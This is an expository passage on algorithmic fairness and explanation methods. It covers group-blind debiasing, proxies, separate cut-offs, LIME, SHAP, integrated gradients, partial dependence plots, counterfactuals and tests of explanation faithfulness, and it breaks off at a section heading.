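American employment law restricts both decisions based on a protected characteristic and neutral-looking practices that needlessly exclude a group. An employer whose model selects few women may therefore want more equal hiring rates from a model that doesn't take sex as an input. Researchers have designed training methods that use each past candidate's sex to adjust the model until its hiring rates for men and women are closer, but the finished model runs without that information. Lipton and colleagues call these methods *disparate learning processes*.

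To show the side effects, they simulated 2,000 job candidates, half of them women. The men had 11 years of work experience on average and the women had 5. Past hiring depended on experience alone, and the chance of being hired passed 50% at about ten years. The data also included hair length, which had not affected hiring but was greater on average among women.

Lipton and colleagues report that a model trained only for accuracy used experience and ignored hair length. It matched 96% of past decisions, and women's hiring rate was 26% of men's. They then applied a published group-blind method, meant to help women by equalising the rates. Women's hiring rate rose to 105% of men's, and accuracy fell to 74%. The new model favoured candidates with long hair, and it hired several long-haired men whose experience would not have been enough. It also rejected several of the best-qualified women, who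 had more than 12 years of experience, because their hair was short.

Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because "accuracy" here means agreement with an employer who hired far fewer women. Any method that equalises the hiring rates must disagree with many of those decisions. The hair-length rule arose because the model had to meet a parity goal without using sex in its decisions, and hair length carried information about sex. If no input had carried that information, a group-blind model could have equalised the rates only by some trivial rule, such as hiring everybody.

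This example differs from the lender's. Hair length did not help predict the label, and ordinary training gave it no weight. The experiment shows that irrelevant inputs gain weight when the training goal rewards knowing the group but the rules forbid using the group as an input. It does not show that a ban alone is enough to cause this.

### Why separate cut-offs do better

Lipton and colleagues prove that an employer who wants a particular balance between men's and women's hiring rates, with as few errors as possible, should use sex openly. If P is the probability that a candidate is suitable, given the inputs and the candidate's sex, then the most accurate rule without a parity goal hires everyone with P above 0.5. Rejecting a woman with P = 0.45 is right 55% of the time and hiring her is right 45% of the time, so hiring her reduces the expected number of correct decisions by 0.10. For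 a woman with P = 0.20, the reduction is 0.60.

The most accurate way to hire more women is therefore to start with those just below 0.5 and work down, and the most accurate way to hire fewer men is to reject those just above 0.5 first and work up. The result is one cut-off for women and another for men. Any other rule with the same two hiring rates must pass over someone in favour of a candidate of the same sex with a lower P, so it can't be more accurate.

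They also compared the two approaches on the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at an American university. The real admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other, so they created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the data. The other inputs predicted gender only weakly (an AUC of 0.59), mostly through country of origin and field of interest. The group-blind method newly rejected 43 applicants, including five women whose other details resembled men's. Many of the applicants who gained were men whose details resembled women's.

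The group-blind method could not raise women's admission rate above 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs for men and women raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% if the university accepted a loss of less than 1% in accuracy. On all five public datasets tested, separate cut-offs also brought the groups' rates closer to equality than the group-blind method did, at the same accuracy. These comparisons all use one group-blind algorithm, which finds only approximate solutions. Another might do better, but the proof shows that none can beat the best pair of cut-offs.

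*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes another problem with a group-blind method. It favours applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in more male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This puts a woman who applies to study machine learning at a disadvantage because few women did so before her, and the policy risks reinforcing the pattern it should correct.

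One might hope that a cleverer group-blind method would avoid inferring the group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that the best one does not, at least for two groups and under mild assumptions. They looked for the most accurate prediction rule that never sees the group but gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. The best rule depends on a person's inputs x through just two numbers. One is the expected outcome, E[y | x]. The other is proportional to

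P(group 1 | x) / p₁ − P(group 2 | x) / p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. This is an estimate of which group the person belongs to. It is positive when her inputs are more typical of group 1 and negative when they are more typical of group 2. Two people with the same expected outcome can therefore receive different predictions because one of them looks more like a member of a particular group. In general the best rule also fails to preserve the ranking within a group, which is what happened to the short-haired women.

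*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to rules that only have to come close to parity. In one version, the solution pairs each person with someone whose inputs point to the other group and moves their predictions towards each other. For a given partner, a person's prediction moves further the more strongly her inputs point to her own group. The paper also finds that the shortcut of guessing each person's group and correcting the predictions as if the guess were right generally fails to achieve parity.

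### When deletion works

Deleting a factor does ensure that two applicants who are alike in every other recorded respect get the same score, whatever group they belong to. That may be enough for someone who thinks discrimination means treating such people differently.

Removing the factor also eliminates its influence when no remaining input, or combination of inputs, is correlated with it. Tan and colleagues make this point but doubt that any large real-world dataset meets the condition. It is more realistic to hope that the remaining inputs are only weakly correlated with the factor. In their most extreme test with biased labels, Ceccon and colleagues left the disadvantaged group with no favourable training labels. In census data that strongly encoded gender, the gap between men and women in how often people who merited a favourable prediction received one grew from 0.08 to 0.55. In census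 data that weakly encoded race, the gap between racial groups grew only from 0.05 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. Removing the inputs most correlated with the attribute, one by one, also reduced the effect of the biased labels.

The biased labels still did harm when the proxies were weak. In the second set of census data, favourable predictions became less common in the advantaged group as well, because the model couldn't distinguish between the groups.

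*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) warns that removing every input correlated with a sensitive attribute may leave a virtually useless predictor, and that it may be impossible to find all such inputs in advance in a large dataset. Companies may also resist removing inputs such as web-browsing patterns, which are correlated with sensitive attributes but are very useful for recommending products.

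Removing the factor can even backfire when a person makes the final decision. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analyse a decision-maker who believes that two groups differ more than they do. A prediction that ignores group membership does not help her correct that belief, so her decisions may be more unequal than if the prediction had included group membership.

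They also ran an experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates than men on average, although the women had done better. When participants saw an average for the person's own gender, the difference almost disappeared. The results are preliminary, and participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to maths scores among women, rather than believed that women do worse than similar men. Even so, deleting a factor may make a model's predictions more equal without making a loan officer's decisions more equal.

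### When a proxy is also a good reason

An input can be legitimate even if it correlates with a protected attribute. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict which school pupils would get poor grades and found that it used whether pupils studied very little, which was a proxy for alcohol consumption. They judged this use appropriate because studying is relevant to grades. They also accepted the use of income, a proxy for health, in a model for advertising credit cards. They were more doubtful about a model that gave worse results to people with more children. These are moral and legal judgments that cannot be made by measuring correlation.

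Many inputs are partly a legitimate reason and partly a stand-in for a forbidden one. Suppose that living in the district raises losses a little, perhaps because a large local employer has closed, and that the best prediction is 2x + 3z + 0.4p. When the lender deletes ethnicity (z), the weight on district (p) becomes 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9. About a fifth of that weight is legitimate and the rest reflects ethnicity, but the model contains only the total. The lender can truthfully say that the district predicts losses, and an applicant who lives there cannot show how much of her score comes from the closure rather than from her neighbours' ethnicity.

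The lender could separate the two parts by training with z. It would recover the weights 2, 3 and 0.4, and could then enter the same average value of z for every applicant. If half of all applicants belong to the group, the rule becomes 2x + 0.4p + 1.5. Ethnicity no longer affects anyone's result, and the district counts only for its own contribution. *Fairness-aware machine learning* likewise advises using race when building a model but not when making decisions. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, also propose a method to eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning the contentious inputs would. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) suggest, among other legal remedies, requiring firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of the non-suspect inputs.

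For a model that adds up weighted inputs, this works better than deletion. But it requires the lender to collect the data it may be trying not to hold. If the district and the group overlap almost completely, the lender can't reliably tell from the data how to divide the weight between them. A neural network has no single weight to neutralise, because the effect of ethnicity may depend on every other input. The method also leaves in place any difference that comes through x. If one group has more debt because of past discrimination, its members will still get worse scores.

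### Using the attribute openly

Lipton and colleagues prefer to let the decision rule use the attribute openly, with a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs are more accurate and keep the ranking within each group, and an employer can set them so that no member of the disadvantaged group loses a place. They are also easier to understand. A policymaker can debate whether the gap between two cut-offs is too large, whereas the settings of a group-blind method mean little to anyone outside the field. The underlying probabilities also stay intact, so everyone can see what the model estimated and what the employer then decided.

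The most immediate objection to separate cut-offs is that many laws forbid them. There is also a moral objection, because a man who misses the cut-off for men but would have passed the one for women has lost a job because of his sex, and he can prove it. Lipton and colleagues accept that such a policy may itself count as discrimination in some settings, and that it leaves open when to use it and how far to go. They mention Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented at universities and also face discrimination in admissions. It is not obvious whether a separate cut-off for them should be higher or lower.

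Xiang (2022) argues that reducing algorithmic bias requires protected attributes or proxies for them, and describes the underlying conflict as one between two principles. *Anti-classification* forbids sorting people by protected attributes, while *anti-subordination* calls for ending the disadvantage of particular groups. A supporter of anti-classification can accept everything Lipton and colleagues prove and still reject separate cut-offs, because the proof concerns accuracy and hiring rates, not whether it is right to judge someone by her group. But the same person should also be uneasy about group-blind methods, because they too sort people by group, but invisibly and less accurately.

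The proof is hard to apply in practice. It assumes that the employer knows each candidate's true probability of being suitable, but estimates for a small or poorly recorded group may be far off. Often the organisation also doesn't know who belongs to which group.

As a middle course, *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could limit how much proxy power an algorithm may have, and set the limits over time as courts and developers learn more about particular variables. Such limits would have to apply to combinations of inputs, because the lender's thirty weak proxies would each pass a limit on single variables but together would still add 2.7 to an applicant's predicted loss.

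## How do the main post-hoc explanation methods work?

Most post-hoc methods explain a black-box model's decisions by altering the inputs, running the model again and comparing the outputs. They differ mainly in which altered inputs they use. This choice matters most when inputs are correlated, as they are whenever a forbidden factor has proxies.

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients produce *feature attributions*, which give each input a number for its share in the output. Partial dependence plots show how a model responds to one input across a whole population, and counterfactual explanations name a change that would have altered a decision. (Training a readable model to imitate the black box and asking a language model for its reasons are different approaches.)

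### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method designed to show which features of a single case pushed the model's output up or down. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may be simple near one case, just as a curve looks nearly straight if you zoom in far enough.

One of their examples is a classifier that sorts online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain its output for one post, LIME takes these steps:

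1. List the words in the post.
2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the output.
4. Weight each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model, which adds up weights for a handful of words, to the recorded outputs.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

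Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, the sum runs over the copies z, and Ω(g) is a penalty that stops g from using more than a set number of words. The weight of a copy is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

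The classifier labeled 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the hospital markings on chest X-rays.

LIME only requires being able to run the model on chosen inputs. For a random forest of 1,000 trees, an explanation based on 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop. An explanation for a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

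LIME deletes words without regard to which words go together, so many of the copies are texts that nobody would write. With loan records, the same approach can produce records of applicants who could not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that the simple model may be unable to represent what the classifier does. For example, if a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", highlighting parts of the photograph won't explain why. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and telling the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies adds further uncertainty.

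### SHAP and Shapley values

LIME's weighting formula and its σ are matters of judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead starts from properties that an attribution should have. Its method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula for dividing the gains from a joint venture among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and divides among them the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output.

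Imagine knowing nothing about an applicant. The best guess at her output is the average. Now reveal her inputs one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves at each step. The movement can depend on the order, so repeat this for every possible order. An input's average movement is its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The sum runs over all such sets. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

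Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties together. The values add up to the output being explained, an absent input is assigned zero, and the value assigned to an input does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three properties, but with a different set of weights, LIME's fitting step computes Shapley values. This method, called Kernel SHAP, requires only the ability to run the model and some typical data to fill in the inputs not yet revealed.

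The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. Software therefore estimates the result from samples or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as Tree SHAP for models made of decision trees.

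For a model that adds up weighted inputs, and whose inputs are independent, the formula shrinks to

φᵢ = weight × (this person's value − the average value)

After the lender deleted ethnicity, its model learned the rule 2x + 1.5p + 0.9q + 0.3, where x is debt, p is 1 if the applicant lives in the district and q is 1 if she shops at the chain. Suppose an applicant has a debt of 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5, and both lives in the district and shops at the chain. Half of all applicants live in the district, and half shop at the chain. Her Shapley values are 0.8 for debt, 0.75 for the district and 0.45 for shopping. They add up to 2.0, the amount by which her predicted loss exceeds the average. Debt has the largest single value, although the district and the chain, which carry the influence of ethnicity, together account for 1.2.

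### Two flags, two answers

Lundberg and Lee's proof doesn't settle how the software should fill in the unknown inputs when it computes v(S). It can draw them from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs, which gives *interventional* Shapley values. Or it can draw them only from people who match the known inputs, which gives *observational* Shapley values. The two agree when inputs are independent but can differ widely when inputs are correlated.

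Suppose a model outputs 10 for anyone who lives in a certain postcode and 0 for everyone else. The people who live there are exactly the members of a certain group. The data has a flag for the postcode, and an auditor has added a second flag for the group, which the model doesn't take as an input. Half the population has both flags at 1 and half has both at 0, so the average output is 5. The output for a person with both flags at 1 is 10, which is 5 above the average, and this difference is to be divided between the two flags.

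| What is known | Expected output if the unknown flag varies independently | Expected output if the unknown flag matches the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Postcode flag is 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Group flag is 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Both flags are 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the unknown flag varies independently, learning the postcode adds 5 whether it comes first or second, and learning the group adds nothing, so the postcode gets 5 and the group gets 0. If the unknown flag matches the known one, whichever flag is learned first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5 when averaged over the two orders.

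Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use almost the same example to argue that only the interventional answer is right. They argue that an explanation of a model should identify what causes its output, and within this model only the postcode does. Setting the group flag to 0 changes nothing, however postcode and group are related in the world. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with observational values but simplified the computation by assuming that inputs are independent. Janzing and colleagues think this simplification is the correct method and that attempts to "improve" on it are mistaken.

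Their opponents object that interventional values depend on the model's outputs for people who don't exist, such as a group member who lives outside the postcode. That does no harm here, since the model doesn't use group membership. But a random forest with dozens of correlated inputs may give erratic outputs for combinations that weren't in its training data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default using records from LendingClub, an American lending platform. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by each kind of Shapley value, then set the top ones to the population average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants a better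 score should therefore prefer that ranking, since the observational one can include inputs that the model ignores, and changing those does not affect the score.

The goal of another experiment was to learn about the world instead of the model. It combined real gene measurements from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational values recovered more of the 40. When several genes are closely correlated, a model may pick one of them more or less arbitrarily, and observational values spread the credit to the others.

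The interventional answer of 5 and 0 shows an auditor which inputs the model reads. If the law only forbids using the group as an input, this answer shows that the lender has complied. The observational answer of 2.5 and 2.5 shows that knowing a person's group is as informative about the output as knowing her postcode. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body-mass index was not an input, but it received credit under observational values because it is correlated with the inputs. They suggest using this effect to detect when a model implicitly depends on an attribute that its developers left out, though they add that an ordinary check for correlations could also find such links.

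An auditor should compute both the interventional and the observational values. The interventional values alone, 5 and 0, don't show that every member of the group gets a 10 and everyone else gets a 0. With only the observational values, 2.5 and 2.5, the auditor can't tell whether the lender complied, because a model that read the group flag and ignored the postcode would get the same values. Interventional values distinguish the two models, since the one that read the group flag would get 0 for the postcode and 5 for the group. Observational values also require data on the group, because without the group column the postcode gets all 5 under either version.

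*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions of SHAP as controversial, while Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, define SHAP by its observational form without comment. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which uses knowledge of real-world cause and effect to separate an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. A lender that reports "SHAP values" should say which version it used.

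### Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

A neural network's output usually changes smoothly as its inputs change, so one can calculate how fast it changes when a single input xᵢ changes slightly. This rate is the *gradient* for that input, ∂f/∂xᵢ. A *saliency map* colours each pixel of an image by its gradient, often multiplied by the pixel's brightness, to show where a tiny change would affect the output most.

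Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that relying on the gradient can miss inputs that matter a great deal. Suppose a credit score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income rises from nothing to $50,000, and then stays at 1. For an applicant who earns $100,000, a small change in income wouldn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. Income is therefore given no importance, although her score would have been 0 without it. LIME can fail in the same way if all its altered copies of the applicant have incomes above $50,000.

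*Integrated gradients* is their solution. It starts from a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x

With a baseline of zero income, the gradient is 1/50,000 per dollar over the first half of the line and zero over the second half, so the average is 1/100,000. Multiplying by $100,000 gives income an attribution of 1, her entire score. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for x and the output for the baseline. Between 20 and 300 points along the line are usually enough to estimate the average gradient, and users can tell whether they need more by comparing the sum of the attributions with that difference.

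The choice of baseline affects the attributions. If the baseline is black, any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a drawback for X-rays, where air appears dark.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that meets a set of reasonable principles. Other researchers found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved corrected versions of the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Such principles still leave room for disagreement. Suppose a lender uses the lower of two ratings, and an applicant has a 1 and a 3. Against a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the rating of 1 because it determines the result. Shapley values give each rating half because the result would be zero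 if either were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients normally requires access to the network itself, since a vendor's scoring service returns outputs but not gradients. It doesn't work on decision trees or random forests, whose outputs change in jumps. It doesn't assume that inputs are independent, but the line from the baseline can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, such as half-darkened photographs. In the two-flag example, with both flags at 0 as the baseline, the postcode gets 10 and the group gets 0. The total is 10 instead of 5 because the comparison is with the baseline, not the average person.

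Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the eye, from photographs of the retina. The method highlighted a few small areas that appeared to be lesions. The researchers hoped specialists could use such images to decide borderline cases. The network was a research model, so the demonstration is little evidence of what clinics use today.

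### Partial dependence plots

The methods so far explain one decision at a time. An insurer or regulator may instead want to know how a model treats age in general. A *partial dependence plot*, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced, answers this by brute force. Take the records of n customers, change everyone's age to 20, leave everything else as it was, and average the model's predictions. Then do the same for 21, 22 and so on, and plot the averages:

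PD(a) = (1/n) × [f(a, r₁) + … + f(a, rₙ)]

where a is the age and rᵢ stands for the rest of customer i's record. This requires only a set of records and the ability to run the model on them.

If age is independent of the other inputs, the plot shows its average effect accurately. Otherwise the calculation includes people who are unlikely to exist. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. To find the average prediction for a height of two metres, the calculation assigns that height to everyone, including people who weigh less than 50 kg. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) explains that flexible models can't predict reliably so far from their training data.

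One could average only over people who really are about two metres tall, but the plot would then mix the effect of height with the effect of weight. In the example with the two flags, the partial dependence plot for the group is flat at 5 because the model ignores the group, while a plot that averages only over real members and real non-members rises from 0 to 10. Interventional and observational Shapley values differ in the same way.

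Apley proposes *accumulated local effects* as an alternative. One takes people who really are about two metres tall, changes only their height by a small amount, and averages the change in the prediction. Repeating this at every height and adding up the average changes gives a curve that avoids most of the impossible people and doesn't attribute the effect of weight to height.

A partial dependence plot can also hide effects by averaging them. If a model raises prices for women as they get older and lowers them for men, the line may be flat, and a reader would conclude that age doesn't matter. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) recommends drawing a separate curve for each person, which would show the two opposite trends.

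Huang and Hooker say that insurers routinely present such plots alongside their pricing models. They warn that the averages can include unrealistic combinations, such as a young driver with decades of experience, and that a company can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look neutral.

### Counterfactual explanations

To find a change that would have secured the loan, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* searches for an altered record x′ that gets the desired output y′ but differs as little as possible from the real record x. It minimises

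λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people. This makes it possible to compare a change in income with a change in age. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squaring them, also favours answers that alter only a few inputs.

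The choice of distance formula affects how useful the explanations are. The paper describes a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The goal was to find what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With squared, unscaled distances, the search proposed an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student who had 2.7. It also gave some students negative or fractional values for race, which the data record as 0 for White and 1 for Black. With scaled distances, and race restricted to 0 or 1, the answers became readable. One Black student would have had an average prediction if the exam score had been 33.5 instead of 28 and the student had been White.

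When a counterfactual changes someone's race, the prediction for that person depends on race. But a prediction can also depend on race when the counterfactual leaves race unchanged. The same network used race, yet its counterfactuals for White students involved only the exam. A counterfactual describes one way to get a different outcome and leaves out other things the decision depends on. In the two-flag example, it would show that living outside the postcode would have changed the output from 10 to 0. It would not include the group, because the group is not an input to the model.

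An applicant can receive a counterfactual without seeing the model, but whoever computes it must be able to run the model many times. Gradients make the search easier. The method treats each input as if it could change by itself. The paper defends this by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build, and that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their records, where one error may well be independent of another. This defence is weaker when an applicant takes the counterfactual as advice. A 32-year-old who needs more savings, for example, would be 34 by the time she had saved enough, so her age would change too.

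### Where organisations use these methods

The best figures on the use of explanation methods come from finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and FCA survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some method of explanation. The most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%. These figures are not limited to decisions about customers. Gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of all uses. These models usually combine many small decision trees, which suits Tree SHAP but rules out integrated gradients.

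Regulators have started to mention these tools by name. In its guidance, the international body of insurance supervisors says that insurers could allow complex AI only when it is used with tools such as Shapley values or LIME (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, 2025). It also recognises that the tools have limits and suggests simpler models where the risks are high. The Bank for International Settlements is working with regulators in Hong Kong and Britain to build prototype explanation tools for supervisors (A&O Shearman, *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models*, 2025).

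There seem to be no comparable figures for hospitals or employers, or for how often lenders send counterfactuals to the people they refuse. Access to the model is an obvious obstacle in hiring, since outside suppliers provided 65% of the AI that firms in the Bank of England survey used for human resources. An employer that can only send candidates through a supplier's system can't compute gradients. It could still use LIME, Kernel SHAP or a search for counterfactuals, but only if the supplier lets it submit thousands of invented candidates to explain one real candidate's score.

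## Do post-hoc explanations show what drives the output?

A post-hoc method produces an explanation for any model. SHAP will divide the output of a network with random weights among its input features, just as it does for a good model. The true reason for an output is usually unknown, so nobody can check the explanation against it.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They delete the inputs that an explanation names and check whether the output changes, scramble the model's parameters and check whether the explanation changes, or train a model to decide for a known reason and check whether the explanation identifies it. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary by task or model.

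### Deleting and keeping inputs

Suppose an explanation names a set of inputs, R, as the reasons for a decision, and s is the model's score for that decision. Two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = s(all inputs) − s(all inputs except R)

sufficiency = s(all inputs) − s(R alone)

If the inputs in R drove the decision, deleting them should lower the score a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those inputs should lower the score very little, so low sufficiency is good. To remove inputs from a text, the tester deletes or masks words. A loan record can't have gaps, so she replaces the removed values with those of a reference applicant, such as someone the bank approved.

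*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Its example of a refused borrower shows how this happens. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to her refusal score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5, regardless of the rest of her record. Her score is therefore 9.5 higher than the reference applicant's. The table compares four explanations that each name one reason.

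| Reason named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 9.5 | 2 |
| High card use | 4 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Recent credit checks | 2.5 | 7 | 2.5 |

"Short credit history" ties for best on comprehensiveness and for worst on sufficiency, and both calculations are correct. The explanation is good if the borrower takes it to mean that her score would have dropped sharply without this problem, but bad if she takes it to mean that this problem alone would have raised it.

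Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in refusal letters. A letter with two reasons would then list missed payments and credit checks, but not card use. If the card-use figure was wrong, correcting it would lower the applicant's score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed figures, but the letter would not prompt her to check it.

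Deletion can also miss inputs that affect the output. If a model adds a penalty when either of two inputs is bad, and both are, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. The same happens when a model can infer ethnicity from either of two proxies. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no measure is right for every purpose, and that anyone testing an explanation should justify their choice of measure by how people will use the explanation.

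Deleting inputs can also produce records or texts unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output on them may be poor evidence of how it handles real cases. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore calls an attribution faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of changing the inputs and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Most models that people want to explain have not been trained this way.

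One way round this is to retrain the model without the named inputs and see how much accuracy it loses. But people often use post-hoc methods when they have no access to the model (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*). A retrained model can also recover the deleted information from proxies, as the lender's model did after the lender deleted ethnicity. In that case, a small loss of accuracy would not show that the original model ignored the input.

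Some tests of explanations are too easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists one that checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Any method designed to make the attributions add up this way passes automatically.

Despite these problems, the tests show that popular methods capture some real information about a model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored explanations of several models trained on the same data, using a rank correlation on which random explanations score about zero. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

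### Faithfulness after debiasing

El Kacemi and colleagues measured both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in their study of legal documents. To test sufficiency, they ranked the words in each of 200 human-rights cases by SHAP value, kept the top 1%, 5% or 10%, and masked the rest. Keeping only the top 5% changed the ordinary model's predicted probabilities by 0.128 on average. The average change was 0.170 after training with the penalty on stereotyped associations, so the words SHAP ranked highest reproduced the prediction less well. Sufficiency also got worse when they used integrated gradients. The penalty hardly changed comprehensiveness.

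The researchers then repeated the experiment with a penalty that used the same vocabulary but paired the words at random, so that it no longer targeted stereotypes. The sufficiency figure rose almost as much, from 0.123 to 0.162. The loss of faithfulness therefore came from this kind of penalty in general rather than from removing bias. Like the original penalty, the random one left the disparities between groups unchanged.

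The measure may not be reliable here. If SHAP has found the important words, keeping more of them should bring the prediction closer to the original. In the penalised model, the figure instead worsened from 0.160 with 1% of the words kept to 0.180 with 10%. Perhaps the penalty mainly changed how the model reacts to documents that are nearly all masked. El Kacemi and colleagues leave open whether the model's reasoning changed, and suggest repeating the work with measures that don't rely on masking.

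### Randomising the model

Another test is to erase what a network has learned. If an explanation describes that learning, it should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned numbers in image classifiers with random ones. They worked in stages from the output layer down, 17 in the largest network, and recomputed the saliency maps after each stage.

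Maps from the plain gradient changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map at every stage, and so did its combination with GradCAM. What these last two methods highlight therefore does not depend on what the network learned.

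Once the top layers were randomized, the signed attributions from integrated gradients had almost no correlation with the original ones. But the maps still looked similar, and a viewer could make out the outline of a bird after several stages of randomization. The method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the input image stays visible even when the gradients are noise.

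In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new images, since there was no real pattern to learn. For handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and an analyst could have mistaken the maps from integrated gradients for those of a properly trained network. Some saliency maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines sharp changes in brightness without using any model. A neat outline of the object therefore makes a map plausible but is not evidence that the map is faithful.

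These tests can rule out a method for a given purpose, but passing them proves little. The plain gradient passes, although it can miss very important inputs. The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on tasks designed to remove confounding factors, and both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

### Planting a known cause

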